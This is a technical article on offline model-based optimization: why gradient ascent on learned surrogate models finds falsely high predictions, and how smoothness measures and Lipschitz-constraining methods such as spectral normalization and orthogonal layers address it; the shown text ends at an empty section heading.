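# Smoothness and Local-Robustness Regularization of Learned Objective Models

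## Why optimizing a learned model finds false maxima

Smoothness regularization is a family of methods for training a model so that small changes to its input or its weights change its output only a little. These methods matter in design work, where a chemist or an engineer wants the molecule, material or machine with the highest score on some property but can run few tests or none. Instead of new tests, they use a model trained on past tests to predict scores, and a computer searches for the design with the highest prediction. The predictions for the winning designs are often far too high. Smoothing the model is one of several proposed remedies.

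### The offline setting

Researchers call the problem offline model-based optimization. The quantity that the designer wants to maximize is the true objective, $f(x)$ for a design $x$, and nobody can query it during the search. All that the designer has is the offline data: $n$ past designs with their measured scores, $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, and no way of adding more. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a survey of the field, describe the usual procedure. It begins with a surrogate, a model $\hat f$ that takes the place of the true objective. Most often this is a neural network, and training picks the weights $\phi$ that minimize the mean squared error on the offline data:

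$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat f_\phi(x_i) - y_i\right)^2$$

With the weights now fixed, the search adjusts the design. It starts from some design $x_0$ and takes $T$ steps of gradient ascent:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x \hat f(x_t)$$

Here $\nabla_x \hat f$ is the input gradient, the derivative of the surrogate's output with respect to the design, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The designer runs this search from many starting points and collects the end points into one batch. No one measures the true objective until the batch is complete, so the measurements cannot correct the search.

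Optimizing a learned model can find a design better than any in the data. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Design-Bench*, using an objective that is a sum of terms, each depending on a separate part of the design. The data may contain the best setting of every part without containing them all in one design, and a surrogate that has learned the terms can combine them. In their two-dimensional toy problem, with $f(x,y) = -x^2 - y^2$, gradient ascent on a learned model ends much nearer the peak than any data point. To find such designs, however, the search has to move away from the data points, and if it goes far enough it reaches inputs that are "off the data", where the data no longer determine the surrogate's prediction.

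### How search selects for overestimation

A surrogate's prediction is the true value plus an error, $\hat f(x) = f(x) + e(x)$, so the surrogate overestimates wherever $e(x)$ is positive. Squared-error training keeps $e$ small on average over designs like those in the data. The search, however, maximizes the sum $f + e$, and gradient ascent follows $\nabla f + \nabla e$. A step that raises the prediction may raise the true objective or only the error, and the two cannot be distinguished from the surrogate alone. If the steps mostly increase the error, the search ends at a spurious maximum, an input that the surrogate scores high and the true objective does not.

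Ordinary noise in a model's predictions is enough to produce false maxima. Suppose that every candidate has a true score of 50, and that the surrogate's errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The expected overestimation is zero for a candidate picked at random, but not for the candidate with the highest prediction. That candidate's predicted score averages about 57.7 with 10 candidates, 62.5 with 100, 66.2 with 1,000, and 74.3 with a million, while its true score is always 50. The overestimation grows because the search has more errors to choose from, even though the model is equally accurate in each case.

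Equal true values are the extreme case. If the true scores also vary, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, half of the winner's predicted lead over the average is real and half is error. The top pick from 1,000 candidates has a predicted score of about 73 and a true score of about 61. So the selected design can be good even when its predicted score is much too high. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) proves a general bound for errors that average zero and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. When $N$ candidates are screened, the expected overestimation of the winner's score is at most $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}$, where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the errors. The paper also constructs cases in which the overestimation grows at that rate.

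High overall accuracy does not prevent false maxima. Ma and Zhao show that a surrogate can explain arbitrarily close to all of the variance in the true scores and still rank the worst candidate first. A single badly overestimated candidate among very many is enough, because it barely changes the average error and the search returns that candidate.

Learning theory gives a harder limit. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a proof by Balkanski and Singer about a class of convex (bowl-shaped) functions with values between 0 and 1. An algorithm can learn these functions to small average error from a moderate number of samples, and it can easily find the minimum if given the function itself. But from samples alone, no algorithm can guarantee a value much less than 1/2 above the minimum unless the number of samples grows exponentially.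 The samples are enough to predict the function's value at almost every input, but not to locate its minimum. This holds even when the functions have bounded slope, so a well-behaved true objective is not enough to make the procedure reliable. However, Qian and colleagues prove that for several problem classes it is enough for the surrogate to be accurate along the path the optimizer takes, even if it is wrong elsewhere.

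### The likeness to adversarial examples

Image classifiers have a closely related failure. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph with tiny changes to its pixels, that a classifier labels wrongly with high confidence. An attacker can make one by following the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the image, which is the same computation as gradient ascent on a surrogate. This is easier in high dimensions because small errors add up across coordinates. If a model's error has a slope of only 0.01 along each of 5,000 coordinates, moving every coordinate by 0.1 in the right direction shifts the output by 5. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco et al., 2021) draws this comparison and applies it in its training method, which runs gradient ascent from data points to find inputs whose scores the current surrogate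 is likely to overestimate.

Optimizing a learned model resembles attacking a classifier, but two differences matter for everything borrowed from the classifier literature. An attacker keeps the change to the input so small that the correct label stays the same, so the defender can train the model to give a constant answer near the original input. A designer, however, wants the true score to change. The search may also move far from its starting point, for as many steps as the designer allows.

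### Spikes and drift

A surrogate can overestimate the objective in two ways. A spike is a sharp, narrow peak in its predictions close to the data. Drift is a broad upward error that grows gradually as the input moves away from the data.

Suppose designs vary along a single axis and the data lie between 0 and 1. The true objective equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 beyond that. Surrogate A matches it everywhere except for a peak 2 units high and 0.01 wide, in a gap between two neighbouring data points. Surrogate B matches it up to $x = 1$ and then continues along the same line, so at $x = 3$ it predicts 3 when the true value is 1. Both fit the offline data perfectly, and both overestimate by 2 somewhere. But the sides of A's peak have a slope of about 400, while B's slope never exceeds 1, the slope of the true objective on the data. A training rule that capped the slope at 10 would shrink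 A's peak to about 0.05 and leave B unchanged.

Ma and Zhao's experiments show that a model with no spikes can still have a broad error. They fitted ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, to NAS-Bench-201, a table of 15,625 small neural networks with measured accuracies. They then picked the candidate with the highest predicted accuracy from a random set. The prediction was more than two accuracy points too high in 95% of trials with 100 candidates and in every trial with 1,000. Ma and Zhao attribute this to linear extrapolation that systematically overestimates accuracy.

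Random forests and nearest-neighbour models behaved differently on another of their tasks, tuning a regression model's settings. They overestimated up to a third of random candidates by more than the tolerance, yet their failure rate at the top pick fell to zero as the number of candidates grew. Their predictions are averages of observed scores, so they cannot exceed the best score in the training data, even though they change in steps and are not smooth functions of the input. More search therefore does not always mean more overestimation. The effect of more search depends on whether the errors lie where the search goes, which the simple case of independent errors leaves out. On a third task, two ridge models built by the same recipe had nearly equal error rates on random candidates (0.247 and 0.252), but at 1,000 candidates the first failed in none of the trials and the second in all of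 them. These experiments chose from finite lists of candidates, which can easily miss a narrow spike that gradient ascent would climb.

No training method can remove drift entirely. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) relates the irreducible error of offline optimization to the distance between the near-optimal designs and the data. When that distance is large, many different continuations of the true objective fit the offline data equally well.

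### Design-Bench

Most experiments on these questions use Design-Bench, a set of eight tasks that Trabucco and colleagues published with reference implementations of the main methods. Each task supplies offline data and an evaluation oracle that scores the proposed designs at the end. For most tasks, the benchmark withholds the best-scoring designs from the method so that it can still find designs better than those in its data.

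| Task | What the method designs | Evaluation oracle | Best design in the data | Gradient ascent, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | DNA sequence of 8 bases | Complete measurement table | 0.439 | 0.977 |
| TF Bind 10 | DNA sequence of 10 bases | Complete measurement table | 0.467 | 0.657 |
| NAS | Layers of an image classifier | Training and testing the network | 0.436 | 0.433 |
| ChEMBL | Drug-like molecule | Learned model (random forest) | 0.605 | 0.307 |
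| Superconductor | Chemical composition | Learned model (random forest) | 0.400 | 0.518 |
| Ant Morphology | Limbs of a four-legged robot | Physics simulator | 0.565 | 0.293 |
| D'Kitty Morphology | Limbs of another four-legged robot | Physics simulator | 0.884 | 0.874 |
| Hopper Controller | 5,126 weights of a robot's controller | Physics simulator | 1.000 | 1.035 |

Each method proposes 128 designs per task. The 100th percentile score is the best design's score, and the 50th percentile score is the median. Trabucco and colleagues average both over eight runs. They normalize a raw score $y$ as $(y - y_{\min})/(y_{\max} - y_{\min})$, where $y_{\min}$ and $y_{\max}$ are the minimum and maximum scores in the full dataset, including the part withheld from the method. A score above 1 means a design is better than any in the full dataset.

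The failure is clearest on Ant. Gradient ascent started from the 128 best designs in the data and took 200 steps on the surrogate, with no safeguard against false maxima. The best of the 128 resulting designs scored only 0.293, about half the score of the best starting design, and the median was 0.134. On TF Bind 8 and Superconductor, the same procedure comfortably beat the data, and on Superconductor it scored highest of the ten methods compared. The risk from spurious maxima therefore ranges from minor to serious, depending on the task.

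The choice of percentile also matters. The best-of-128 score counts only the best design, which is fair if a laboratory can test all 128 designs but misleading if it can test only three. On D'Kitty, gradient ascent looks almost harmless when judged by its best design (0.874) but poor when judged by its median (0.509).

Scores from the two random-forest oracles warrant more caution than the rest. The rank correlation between the oracles' predictions and measurements held out from their training is 0.71 for ChEMBL and about 0.92 for Superconductor, and Trabucco and colleagues acknowledge that such oracles may not always be accurate. A high score on these tasks shows agreement with a second learned model, which limits what the tasks can show about smoothing.

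### The smoothness proposal

Several remedies do not rely on smoothness. Conservative objective models add a training penalty that lowers predictions at the inputs gradient ascent reaches outside the data. Ensembles train several surrogates and optimize their average or lowest prediction, on the reasoning that separately trained models rarely make the same error. Other methods keep the search near the data, usually with a generative model trained on past designs.

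Smoothness regularization changes the shape of the surrogate. If training makes the prediction insensitive to small changes in the design or in the model's weights, narrow false peaks cannot form, and the search has to follow broader trends, which the data are more likely to support. Researchers define "smooth" mathematically in several ways, and their training methods differ accordingly.

It is an open question whether this removes spurious maxima or only moves them, since a search that no longer stops at a spike may travel further and end in drift. Smoothing may also make the model less accurate, because some true objectives are rugged, with many local optima or large differences in score between similar designs. Trabucco and colleagues plot the score of a D'Kitty robot as they turn one front leg and hold everything else fixed, and a slight turn ruins the score. A surrogate too smooth to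 follow such a drop will overestimate the designs just beyond it.

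## Four meanings of a smooth model

Researchers use "smooth" to describe surrogates in terms of at least four different quantities. The global Lipschitz constant and the local input-gradient norm measure how the prediction responds when the design changes. Surrogate sharpness and loss sharpness measure the effect of changing the weights while the designs stay the same. A surrogate can be smooth by one of these measures and rough by another, so a training method that lowers only one may leave a spurious maximum in place.

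### Changing the design

The global Lipschitz constant is the smallest number $K$ such that

$$|\hat f(u) - \hat f(v)| \le K\,\|u - v\| \quad \text{for all designs } u \text{ and } v,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is ordinary Euclidean length. It is a worst case over the whole domain: moving a design by a distance $r$ changes the prediction by at most $Kr$, wherever the move starts. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey, give its relation to the slope. If $\hat f$ is differentiable, and the straight line between any two designs stays inside the domain, then

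$$K = \sup_x \|\nabla_x \hat f(x)\|,$$

which is the steepest slope anywhere. The reason is that the average slope along a line equals the actual slope at some point on it, so no two designs can differ in score by more than the steepest slope allows. Many neural networks have kinks, because they contain rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. No single gradient exists at a kink. There, Luo and colleagues take all the gradients that nearby points approach, together with the averages of these, and use the largest.

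The local input-gradient norm, $\|\nabla_x \hat f(x)\|$, is the slope at a single design $x$. A move of small length $r$ changes the prediction by at most about $r\,\|\nabla_x \hat f(x)\|$. The norm is easy to compute and measures the same gradient that the search follows. *RoMA* (Yu, Ahn and colleagues, 2021) reduces it at the current candidate before each step of the search. But it describes only one point, and it is zero at the top of every smooth peak, real or spurious. A low value where the search stopped is therefore no evidence that the maximum is real.

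Curvature is a separate property. A function has bounded curvature if its gradient is itself Lipschitz, so that for some finite $\beta$

$$\|\nabla \hat f(u) - \nabla \hat f(v)\| \le \beta\,\|u - v\| \quad \text{for all } u \text{ and } v.$$

The function $|x|$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope jumps from $-1$ to $1$ at zero, so it has no finite $\beta$. The function $x^2$ has a curvature of 2 everywhere, but its slope is unbounded, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. A straight line has zero curvature regardless of its slope.

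Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, needed limits on both slope and curvature, because the planner in that work repeatedly replaces a learned model with its linear approximation. The networks use a rounded version of $|t|$, namely $\sqrt{t^2 + \delta^2}$. Its slope never exceeds 1, whatever the value of $\delta$, but its curvature at zero is $1/\delta$, or 20 at the value of 0.05 that Younger chose. The curvature limits how far a gradient can be trusted:

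$$|\hat f(x + \Delta) - \hat f(x) - \nabla \hat f(x)\cdot\Delta| \le \tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\Delta\|^2.$$

Gradient ascent with a step size below $2/\beta$ therefore raises the prediction at every step until it reaches a point of zero slope. A larger step can overshoot a peak and land where the prediction is lower than before the step. Low curvature thus makes the search on the surrogate well behaved, whether or not the surrogate resembles the true objective.

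### Changing the weights

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, define surrogate sharpness as the largest change in the mean prediction when the weights $\phi$ move by at most $\rho$:

$$R(\phi) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \left|\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f_{\phi+\delta}(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f_\phi(x)\big]\right|.$$

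The symbol $\mathbb{E}_x$ stands for an average over designs. Ideally this would cover the whole design space, but in training it covers the offline data. For small $\rho$ the mean prediction is nearly linear in the weights, which gives the approximation that their method, IGNITE, penalizes:

$$R(\phi) \approx \rho\,\big\|\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}_x[\hat f_\phi(x)]\big\|.$$

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced an earlier method, BOSS, in *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity*. It uses the probability that random noise in the weights shifts the mean prediction by more than a set threshold.

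Loss sharpness replaces the mean prediction with the training loss $L$:

$$S(\phi) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} L(\phi + \delta) - L(\phi).$$

Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that Foret, Kleiner and colleagues developed mainly for image classifiers, is based on this quantity (*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, 2020). The quantity depends on the measured scores because the loss compares predictions with them. Surrogate sharpness uses only the predictions, and Dao and colleagues prefer it because the search tries to increase the predictions and doesn't use the loss.

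When a surrogate fits its data exactly, low loss sharpness guarantees low surrogate sharpness. The squared-error loss is then zero, and after a change of weights it equals the mean squared change in the predictions. This is at least the square of the mean change, so $S(\phi) \ge R(\phi)^2$, with both averages over the offline data. The reverse does not hold, because predictions that rise at some designs and fall at others can leave the mean unchanged.

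### From weight sensitivity to input sensitivity

A designer cares about how the model responds to changes in the design, so the two weight-based measures are useful only if they also limit that response. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, found a connection in the first layer, where the weights multiply the input. A change in either affects the rest of the network only through their product.

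Let $W$ be the matrix of first-layer weights, so that the layer computes $z = Wx$, and let $d = \partial \hat f/\partial z$ be the signal that back-propagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a network, returns to that layer. Since $z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j$, the derivative of the prediction with respect to $W_{ij}$ is $d_i x_j$, and its derivative with respect to $x_j$ is $\sum_i W_{ij} d_i$. In matrix form,

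$$\nabla_W \hat f = d\,x^\top, \qquad \nabla_x \hat f = W^\top d.$$

The norm of the first gradient is exactly $\|d\|\,\|x\|$. The norm of the second is at most $\|W\|_2\,\|d\|$, where $\|W\|_2$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. Eliminating $\|d\|$ gives

$$\|\nabla_x \hat f(x)\| \le \frac{\|W\|_2}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W \hat f(x)\|.$$

If the spectral norm is 3, the design has length 6, and the weight gradient has norm 2, the slope at that design is at most 1. This is only an upper limit, so a prediction can be very sensitive to the weights and still be flat in the design, for instance where $W^\top d$ is zero.

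Ma and Ying extend the inequality from one design to a whole dataset. When the model fits the data exactly, the sum of the curvatures of the squared-error loss over all weight directions equals the mean of $\|\nabla_\phi \hat f(x_i)\|^2$ over the data. A flat minimum of the loss therefore limits the model's mean squared slope at the data points, up to the factor $\|W\|_2^2/\min_i\|x_i\|^2$. They also trained two image networks repeatedly with different learning rates and batch sizes, and found that the average weight gradient and the average input gradient rose and fell together.

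The inequality alone does not explain that result. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, point out that the factor in front varies so much between trained networks that the bound can rise while sharpness falls. Their own bound, which uses the weights of every layer, followed sharpness more consistently. The inequality is also of limited use for surrogates because it applies only to slopes at the data points. Ma and Ying extend it to a small neighbourhood of the data, provided the weight gradients do not grow too fast, but the designs that concern a designer are usually farther away.

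### Where the link breaks

Consider a linear surrogate, $\hat f(x) = w\cdot x + b$. Its input gradient is $w$, so $\|w\|$ is both its slope at every point and its Lipschitz constant. Its weight gradient at a design $x$ is $(x, 1)$: the design itself for $w$, and 1 for $b$. The gradient of the mean prediction is $(\bar x, 1)$, where $\bar x$ is the average design in the data, and the surrogate sharpness is exactly

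$$R = \rho\sqrt{\|\bar x\|^2 + 1}.$$

Surrogate sharpness does not depend on the slope $w$ here. It is the same for a flat surrogate and one with a slope of 1,000, so penalizing it during training would have no effect on the slope. Loss sharpness has the same defect here. At the best fit of a linear model to any data, the rise in squared error under a given change of weights depends only on the designs in the data, not on their scores or $w$.

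The linear model is consistent with Ma and Ying's inequality. Its first-layer matrix is $w$ itself, so the slope is captured entirely by the factor $\|W\|_2$, which a sharpness penalty does not affect. However, the model falls outside Dao and colleagues' theory for IGNITE. They prove that low sharpness on the offline data carries over to unseen designs, but they assume that the mean prediction curves upward in every direction of weight space, and a linear model's mean prediction has no curvature there.

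With a second layer, the slope does affect the weight gradient. Let $\hat f(x) = a\,c\,x$ for a single number $x$, so that the slope is $ac$. The weight gradient at $x$ is $(cx, ax)$. Its squared norm is $(a^2 + c^2)x^2$, which is at least $2|ac|x^2$. A steep model therefore has a large weight gradient wherever $x$ is not zero, and for a given slope the gradient is smallest when $a$ and $c$ are equal in size. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) proves a general version for linear networks with $m$ layers. At the flattest solutions, every layer stretches one particular signal by the $m$-th root of the largest stretch in the whole fitted map.

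Even so, averaging can hide the sensitivity. With data at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$ and $a = c = 10$, the slope is 100. The weight gradients at the two points are $(-10, -10)$ and $(10, 10)$, each with a norm of about 14, and their average is zero. No change in $a$ or $c$ moves the mean prediction, so the surrogate sharpness is zero. The loss sharpness is about $200\rho^2$, because squares do not cancel. Many designers subtract the mean from every input before training, which balances the inputs around zero in this way.

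*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) gives an example of gradients canceling in a classifier. Three training examples have the same input, but two have one label and the third has the other. The best fit gives the majority label a probability of 2/3. At that fit, the average gradient of the loss is zero, but each example's own gradient is not. A published robustness guarantee had assumed that the individual gradients were also zero, and it understated the rise in one example's loss by a factor of more than 210.

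High sharpness is an equally poor sign of steepness. In the two-layer model, $a = c = 1$ and $a = 100, c = 0.01$ describe the same function, with a slope of 1, but $a^2 + c^2$ is 2 for the first and about 10,000 for the second. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows that the same kind of rescaling can make equivalent networks of rectified linear units arbitrarily sharp. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks on which both sharp and flat models generalize perfectly.

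Part of the trouble comes from measuring weight changes in absolute terms. Yu and colleagues instead let the weights of each layer move by a fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of their own norm. Under that rule, changing $w$ in the linear surrogate can shift the mean prediction by as much as $\varepsilon\|w\|\,\|\bar x\|$, so a steeper model is sharper unless the mean input $\bar x$ is zero.

### Three test functions

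Three surrogates on the interval from 0 to 1 illustrate the differences. Suppose the offline data are 11 designs at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, and each surrogate fits its data exactly.

- The steep line is $20x$, with a slope weight and an offset as its two weights.
- The spike is a constant plus a triangular peak 2 units high and 0.01 wide, centred at 0.55. The constant and the peak's height, centre and width are its weights.
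- The ripple is a constant plus $0.01\sin(1000\pi x)$, which completes a cycle every 0.002 and equals zero at all the data points. The constant, the height and the frequency are its weights.

In the table, "yes" means that the measure is clearly higher than for a flat function with the same kind of weights.

| Measure | Steep line | Narrow spike | Fast low ripple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Lipschitz constant | Yes: 20 | Yes: 400 | Yes: 31 |
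| Input-gradient norm at the data points | Yes: 20 | No: 0 | Yes: 31 |
| Largest curvature | No: 0 | Yes: infinite at the corners | Yes: about 99,000 |
| Surrogate sharpness (small $\rho$) | No: $1.12\rho$ | No: $\rho$ | No: about $\rho$ |
| Loss sharpness (small $\rho$) | No: $1.27\rho^2$ | No: $\rho^2$ | No: about $\rho^2$ |

The Lipschitz constant is high for all three, but it does not rank them by the harm they would do. The ripple has a higher Lipschitz constant than the line, although it stays within 0.01 of the constant prediction. That error is negligible in the predicted score but serious for gradient ascent, because the ripple has a local peak every 0.002 and a search with small steps will stop at the first. The line may be correct, if the true objective rises that fast.

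A method that measures slopes only at the data points cannot detect the one function with a large spurious maximum. That function's slope is zero outside a strip 0.01 wide, and no data point falls in the strip. Such a method would have to rely on the network's other regularities to rule out the spike.

The answer is "no" throughout for both weight-based measures, but for the spike this depends on how the network builds it. A network of rectified linear units can make the same peak with three units that switch on at 0.545, 0.55 and 0.555 and contribute slopes of 400, $-800$ and 400. To the right of the peak, all three stay active and their contributions cancel. A small change in any of their weights upsets the cancellation and shifts the predictions at the five data points located from 0.6 to 1. Surrogate sharpness is then about $24\rho$ if each unit's incoming and outgoing weights are equal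 in size, and about $570\rho$ if the incoming weights are all 1. A penalty on sharpness could well discourage a spike of this kind. But the function is the same in all three versions, so the penalty acts on how the network represents the spike and only indirectly on the spike itself.

### The choice of distance

Slope is change in score per unit of distance, so it depends on how we measure the distance between designs. If a predicted score rises by 0.02 per degree of temperature, its slope is 0.02 in degrees and 2 in hundreds of degrees. The surrogate would therefore meet a cap of 1 on the Lipschitz constant in the first unit but exceed it in the second. With several inputs, such as a limb's length and its angle, their relative scaling also determines which input the cap restricts most.

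The choice of norm can matter even more. Luo and colleagues define the Lipschitz constant for different norms, including the maximum norm, which measures only the largest change in any coordinate. The error in the comparison with adversarial examples had a slope of 0.01 along each of 5,000 coordinates, so its Lipschitz constant is about 0.7 for Euclidean distance and 50 for the maximum norm. A move of 0.1 in every coordinate has a Euclidean length of about 7 but a maximum norm of 0.1, so whether it counts as a small perturbation depends on the norm.

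Sequences have no natural units. The usual one-hot code represents each DNA base by four numbers, with a 1 for the base that is present and 0 for the other three. Replacing one base moves the input by $\sqrt 2$, and replacing $k$ bases moves it by $\sqrt{2k}$. A surrogate with Lipschitz constant $K$ can change its prediction by at most $\sqrt 2 K$ for a single substitution, so $K$ must be at least 0.35 for the surrogate to reproduce a substitution that changes the true score by 0.5. The code treats all substitutions as equally large, although one may destroy a sequence's function and another may have no effect. The input gradient describes how the prediction changes between codes, at inputs that correspond to no sequence.

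Yu and colleagues avoid those in-between inputs with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to turn a sequence into a short vector of continuous numbers and back again. The surrogate takes this vector as its input, so RoMA measures and reduces the slope in the learned space. Luo and colleagues show that the Lipschitz constant of two functions applied in turn is at most the product of their constants. A flat surrogate can therefore still respond sharply to a small change in the design if the encoder stretches distances. The same problem affects Opazo's guarantee for a network's internal features. To convert a safe radius in feature space into one for the input, we have to divide it by the Lipschitz constant of the map from inputs to features, and that constant must be proved separately. The scale of a learned space is also arbitrary. Multiplying all its vectors by 10 and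 dividing the surrogate's first-layer weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but cuts the measured slope to a tenth.

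## Limiting the slope of the whole model

The global Lipschitz constant is the surrogate's steepest slope anywhere, so a limit on it applies at every design, including those outside the training data. Measuring the slope at every design is impossible, but a neural network is a series of simple operations, so an upper bound on its slope can be computed from the weights alone. Most methods of smoothing a whole model keep this bound small.

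### The product bound

Consider a network with $n$ layers. Layer $i$ multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W_i$ and adds an offset $b_i$, and an activation function $\sigma$ acts on the result before it enters the next layer. With two layers, for example,

$$\hat f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2.$$

Suppose that two inputs to layer $i$ differ by a vector $a$. The offset $b_i$ cancels when we subtract one output from the other, so the outputs differ by $W_i a$, whose length is at most $\|W_i\|_2\,\|a\|$. If the activation is 1-Lipschitz, as rectified linear units are, it cannot lengthen the difference. Following the difference through all the layers gives

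$$|\hat f(u) - \hat f(v)| \le \|W_n\|_2 \cdots \|W_2\|_2\,\|W_1\|_2\;\|u - v\|.$$

The model's Lipschitz constant is therefore no larger than the product of its layers' spectral norms. Three layers with norms of 2, 1.5 and 1 give a bound of 3.

An activation whose Lipschitz constant is not 1 contributes that constant to the product. Luo and colleagues correct earlier work that gave a constant of 1 for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1. Its steepest slope is 1/4, so with three sigmoid layers the corrected bound is 1/64 of the earlier one. In networks with residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, the block's constant is added to the input's constant of 1. If the block's constant is at most 0.5, the total is at most 1.5.

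The bound can be much too high. Let $W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(2, 0)$ and $W_2 = (0, 3)$, with rectified linear units in between. The first layer doubles the first coordinate and erases the second, while the output layer uses only the second. The spectral norms are 2 and 3, so the bound is 6, but the prediction never changes, so the true constant is 0. The product is calculated as if the direction each layer stretches most were also the one that the next layer stretches most. The resulting errors multiply with depth, so if misalignment halves the stretch at each of ten layers, the bound is about 1,000 times too high. A surrogate can therefore have a high product without having any steep slopes, though a low product does rule them out.

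### Capping each layer

To cap a layer's slope, we need its spectral norm. Power iteration estimates this norm, starting from a random unit vector $v$. Each round multiplies $v$ by $W$ and then by $W^\top$, and rescales the result to length 1. This turns $v$ toward the direction that $W$ stretches most, so $\|Wv\|$ approaches $\|W\|_2$. For $W = \mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$ and a starting vector with equal coordinates, the estimate is 2.24 at the start, 2.98 after one round and 2.9998 after two.

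Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by this estimate and multiplies it by the layer's cap $c$. It usually runs only one round of power iteration per training step and reuses $v$ at the next, since the weights change little between steps. Because $\|Wv\|$ cannot exceed the true norm, an unfinished estimate is too low, and the layer ends up slightly above its cap. A designer who wants a guarantee has to compute the norms accurately after training.

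Normalization of this kind also enlarges layers that were already below the cap. Younger avoids this with a projection after every weight update:

$$\mathrm{proj}(W, c) = \frac{W}{\max(1, \|W\|_2/c)}.$$

A cap of 1 leaves a layer with norm 0.5 unchanged and scales a layer with norm 4 down to a quarter of its size. This scaling shrinks every direction, not only the steepest. For example, $\mathrm{diag}(4, 0.4)$ becomes $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.1)$, so the second direction loses three quarters of its strength although it was already below the cap.

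Orthogonal layers stretch every direction by the same amount. A square matrix with $W^\top W = I$ preserves all lengths, so its spectral norm is exactly 1, and a factor of $K$ on the network's output turns the overall bound into $K$. Luo and colleagues describe several ways of building such layers. The Cayley transform starts from any matrix $B$ with $B^\top = -B$ and computes

$$W = (I + \tfrac12 B)(I - \tfrac12 B)^{-1}.$$

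The result is always orthogonal, so training can adjust $B$ freely without breaking the constraint. The transform cannot produce matrices with $-1$ as an eigenvalue, which in two dimensions excludes all reflections and the 180-degree rotation.

Björck orthogonalization instead moves an ordinary weight matrix toward the nearest orthogonal one. It acts on the singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches its principal directions. In the simplest version, each step replaces a singular value $s$ with $s(3 - s^2)/2$. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. If every value starts between 0 and $\sqrt 3$, no step produces a value above 1. Stopping early therefore leaves the layer within its limit, whereas stopping power iteration early leaves it slightly over.

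### Penalties

A designer can also discourage steepness without fixing a cap, for example by adding $\lambda \sum_i \|W_i\|_2^2$ to the training loss, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training then balances a closer fit against smaller norms. The product of the final norms still bounds the slope at every input, but this bound is unknown until training ends and may be high if the data are hard to fit.

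An input-gradient penalty acts on the slope itself. At each training step, it computes the input gradient at $m$ sampled designs and adds

$$\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \max\big(0,\ \|\nabla_x \hat f(x_j)\| - K\big)^2.$$

The penalty measures the actual slope, so it avoids the looseness of the product bound. In the example with a bound of 6 and a true constant of 0, the penalty is zero. Training takes more computation because it must also differentiate the gradient with respect to the weights.

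The penalty gives no guarantee away from the sampled points. The spike in the earlier test functions is 0.01 wide on an interval of length 1. A hundred random points have a 37% chance of all missing it, though fresh samples at every training step would soon hit it. In ten dimensions, a peak of that width in every direction occupies $10^{-20}$ of the space, so random sampling would essentially never hit it. The product bound applies everywhere, so it covers such a peak even if no sample lands on it.

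### The cost of a tight cap

Capping the product of the layers' spectral norms is stricter than capping the network's true slope, because the product can include stretching that never reaches the output. For example, the function $|x|$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A network with rectified linear units can compute it as $\max(x, 0) + \max(-x, 0)$, using the layers $(1, -1)^\top$ and $(1, 1)$. Each layer has a spectral norm of $\sqrt 2$, so the product is 2. If we scale both layers down to a norm of 1, the network computes $|x|/2$, which has only half the allowed slope.

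The loss occurs because one of the two units always outputs zero and discards its input. Younger instead uses the MaxMin activation, which takes inputs in pairs and returns the larger, then the smaller, $(a, b) \mapsto (\max(a,b), \min(a,b))$. MaxMin discards nothing because it only reorders its inputs. With the layers $(1,-1)^\top/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, each with a norm of 1, a MaxMin network computes $|x|$ exactly. MaxMin can also make the product bound exact in the example with $\mathrm{diag}(2, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$. When the first coordinate is negative, MaxMin moves it into the second position, where the output layer multiplies it by 3, so the slope there is 6.

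Another option is to limit only the total and let training divide it among the layers. *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates* (Moore, Lee and Chen, 2026) takes this approach, and notes that networks restricted to a constant of 1 by orthonormal weights can be too inflexible and unstable to train. If the true objective is steeper than the total allows, the surrogate must be wrong somewhere, whatever the activation and however the total is divided.

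### Learned limits for a walking robot

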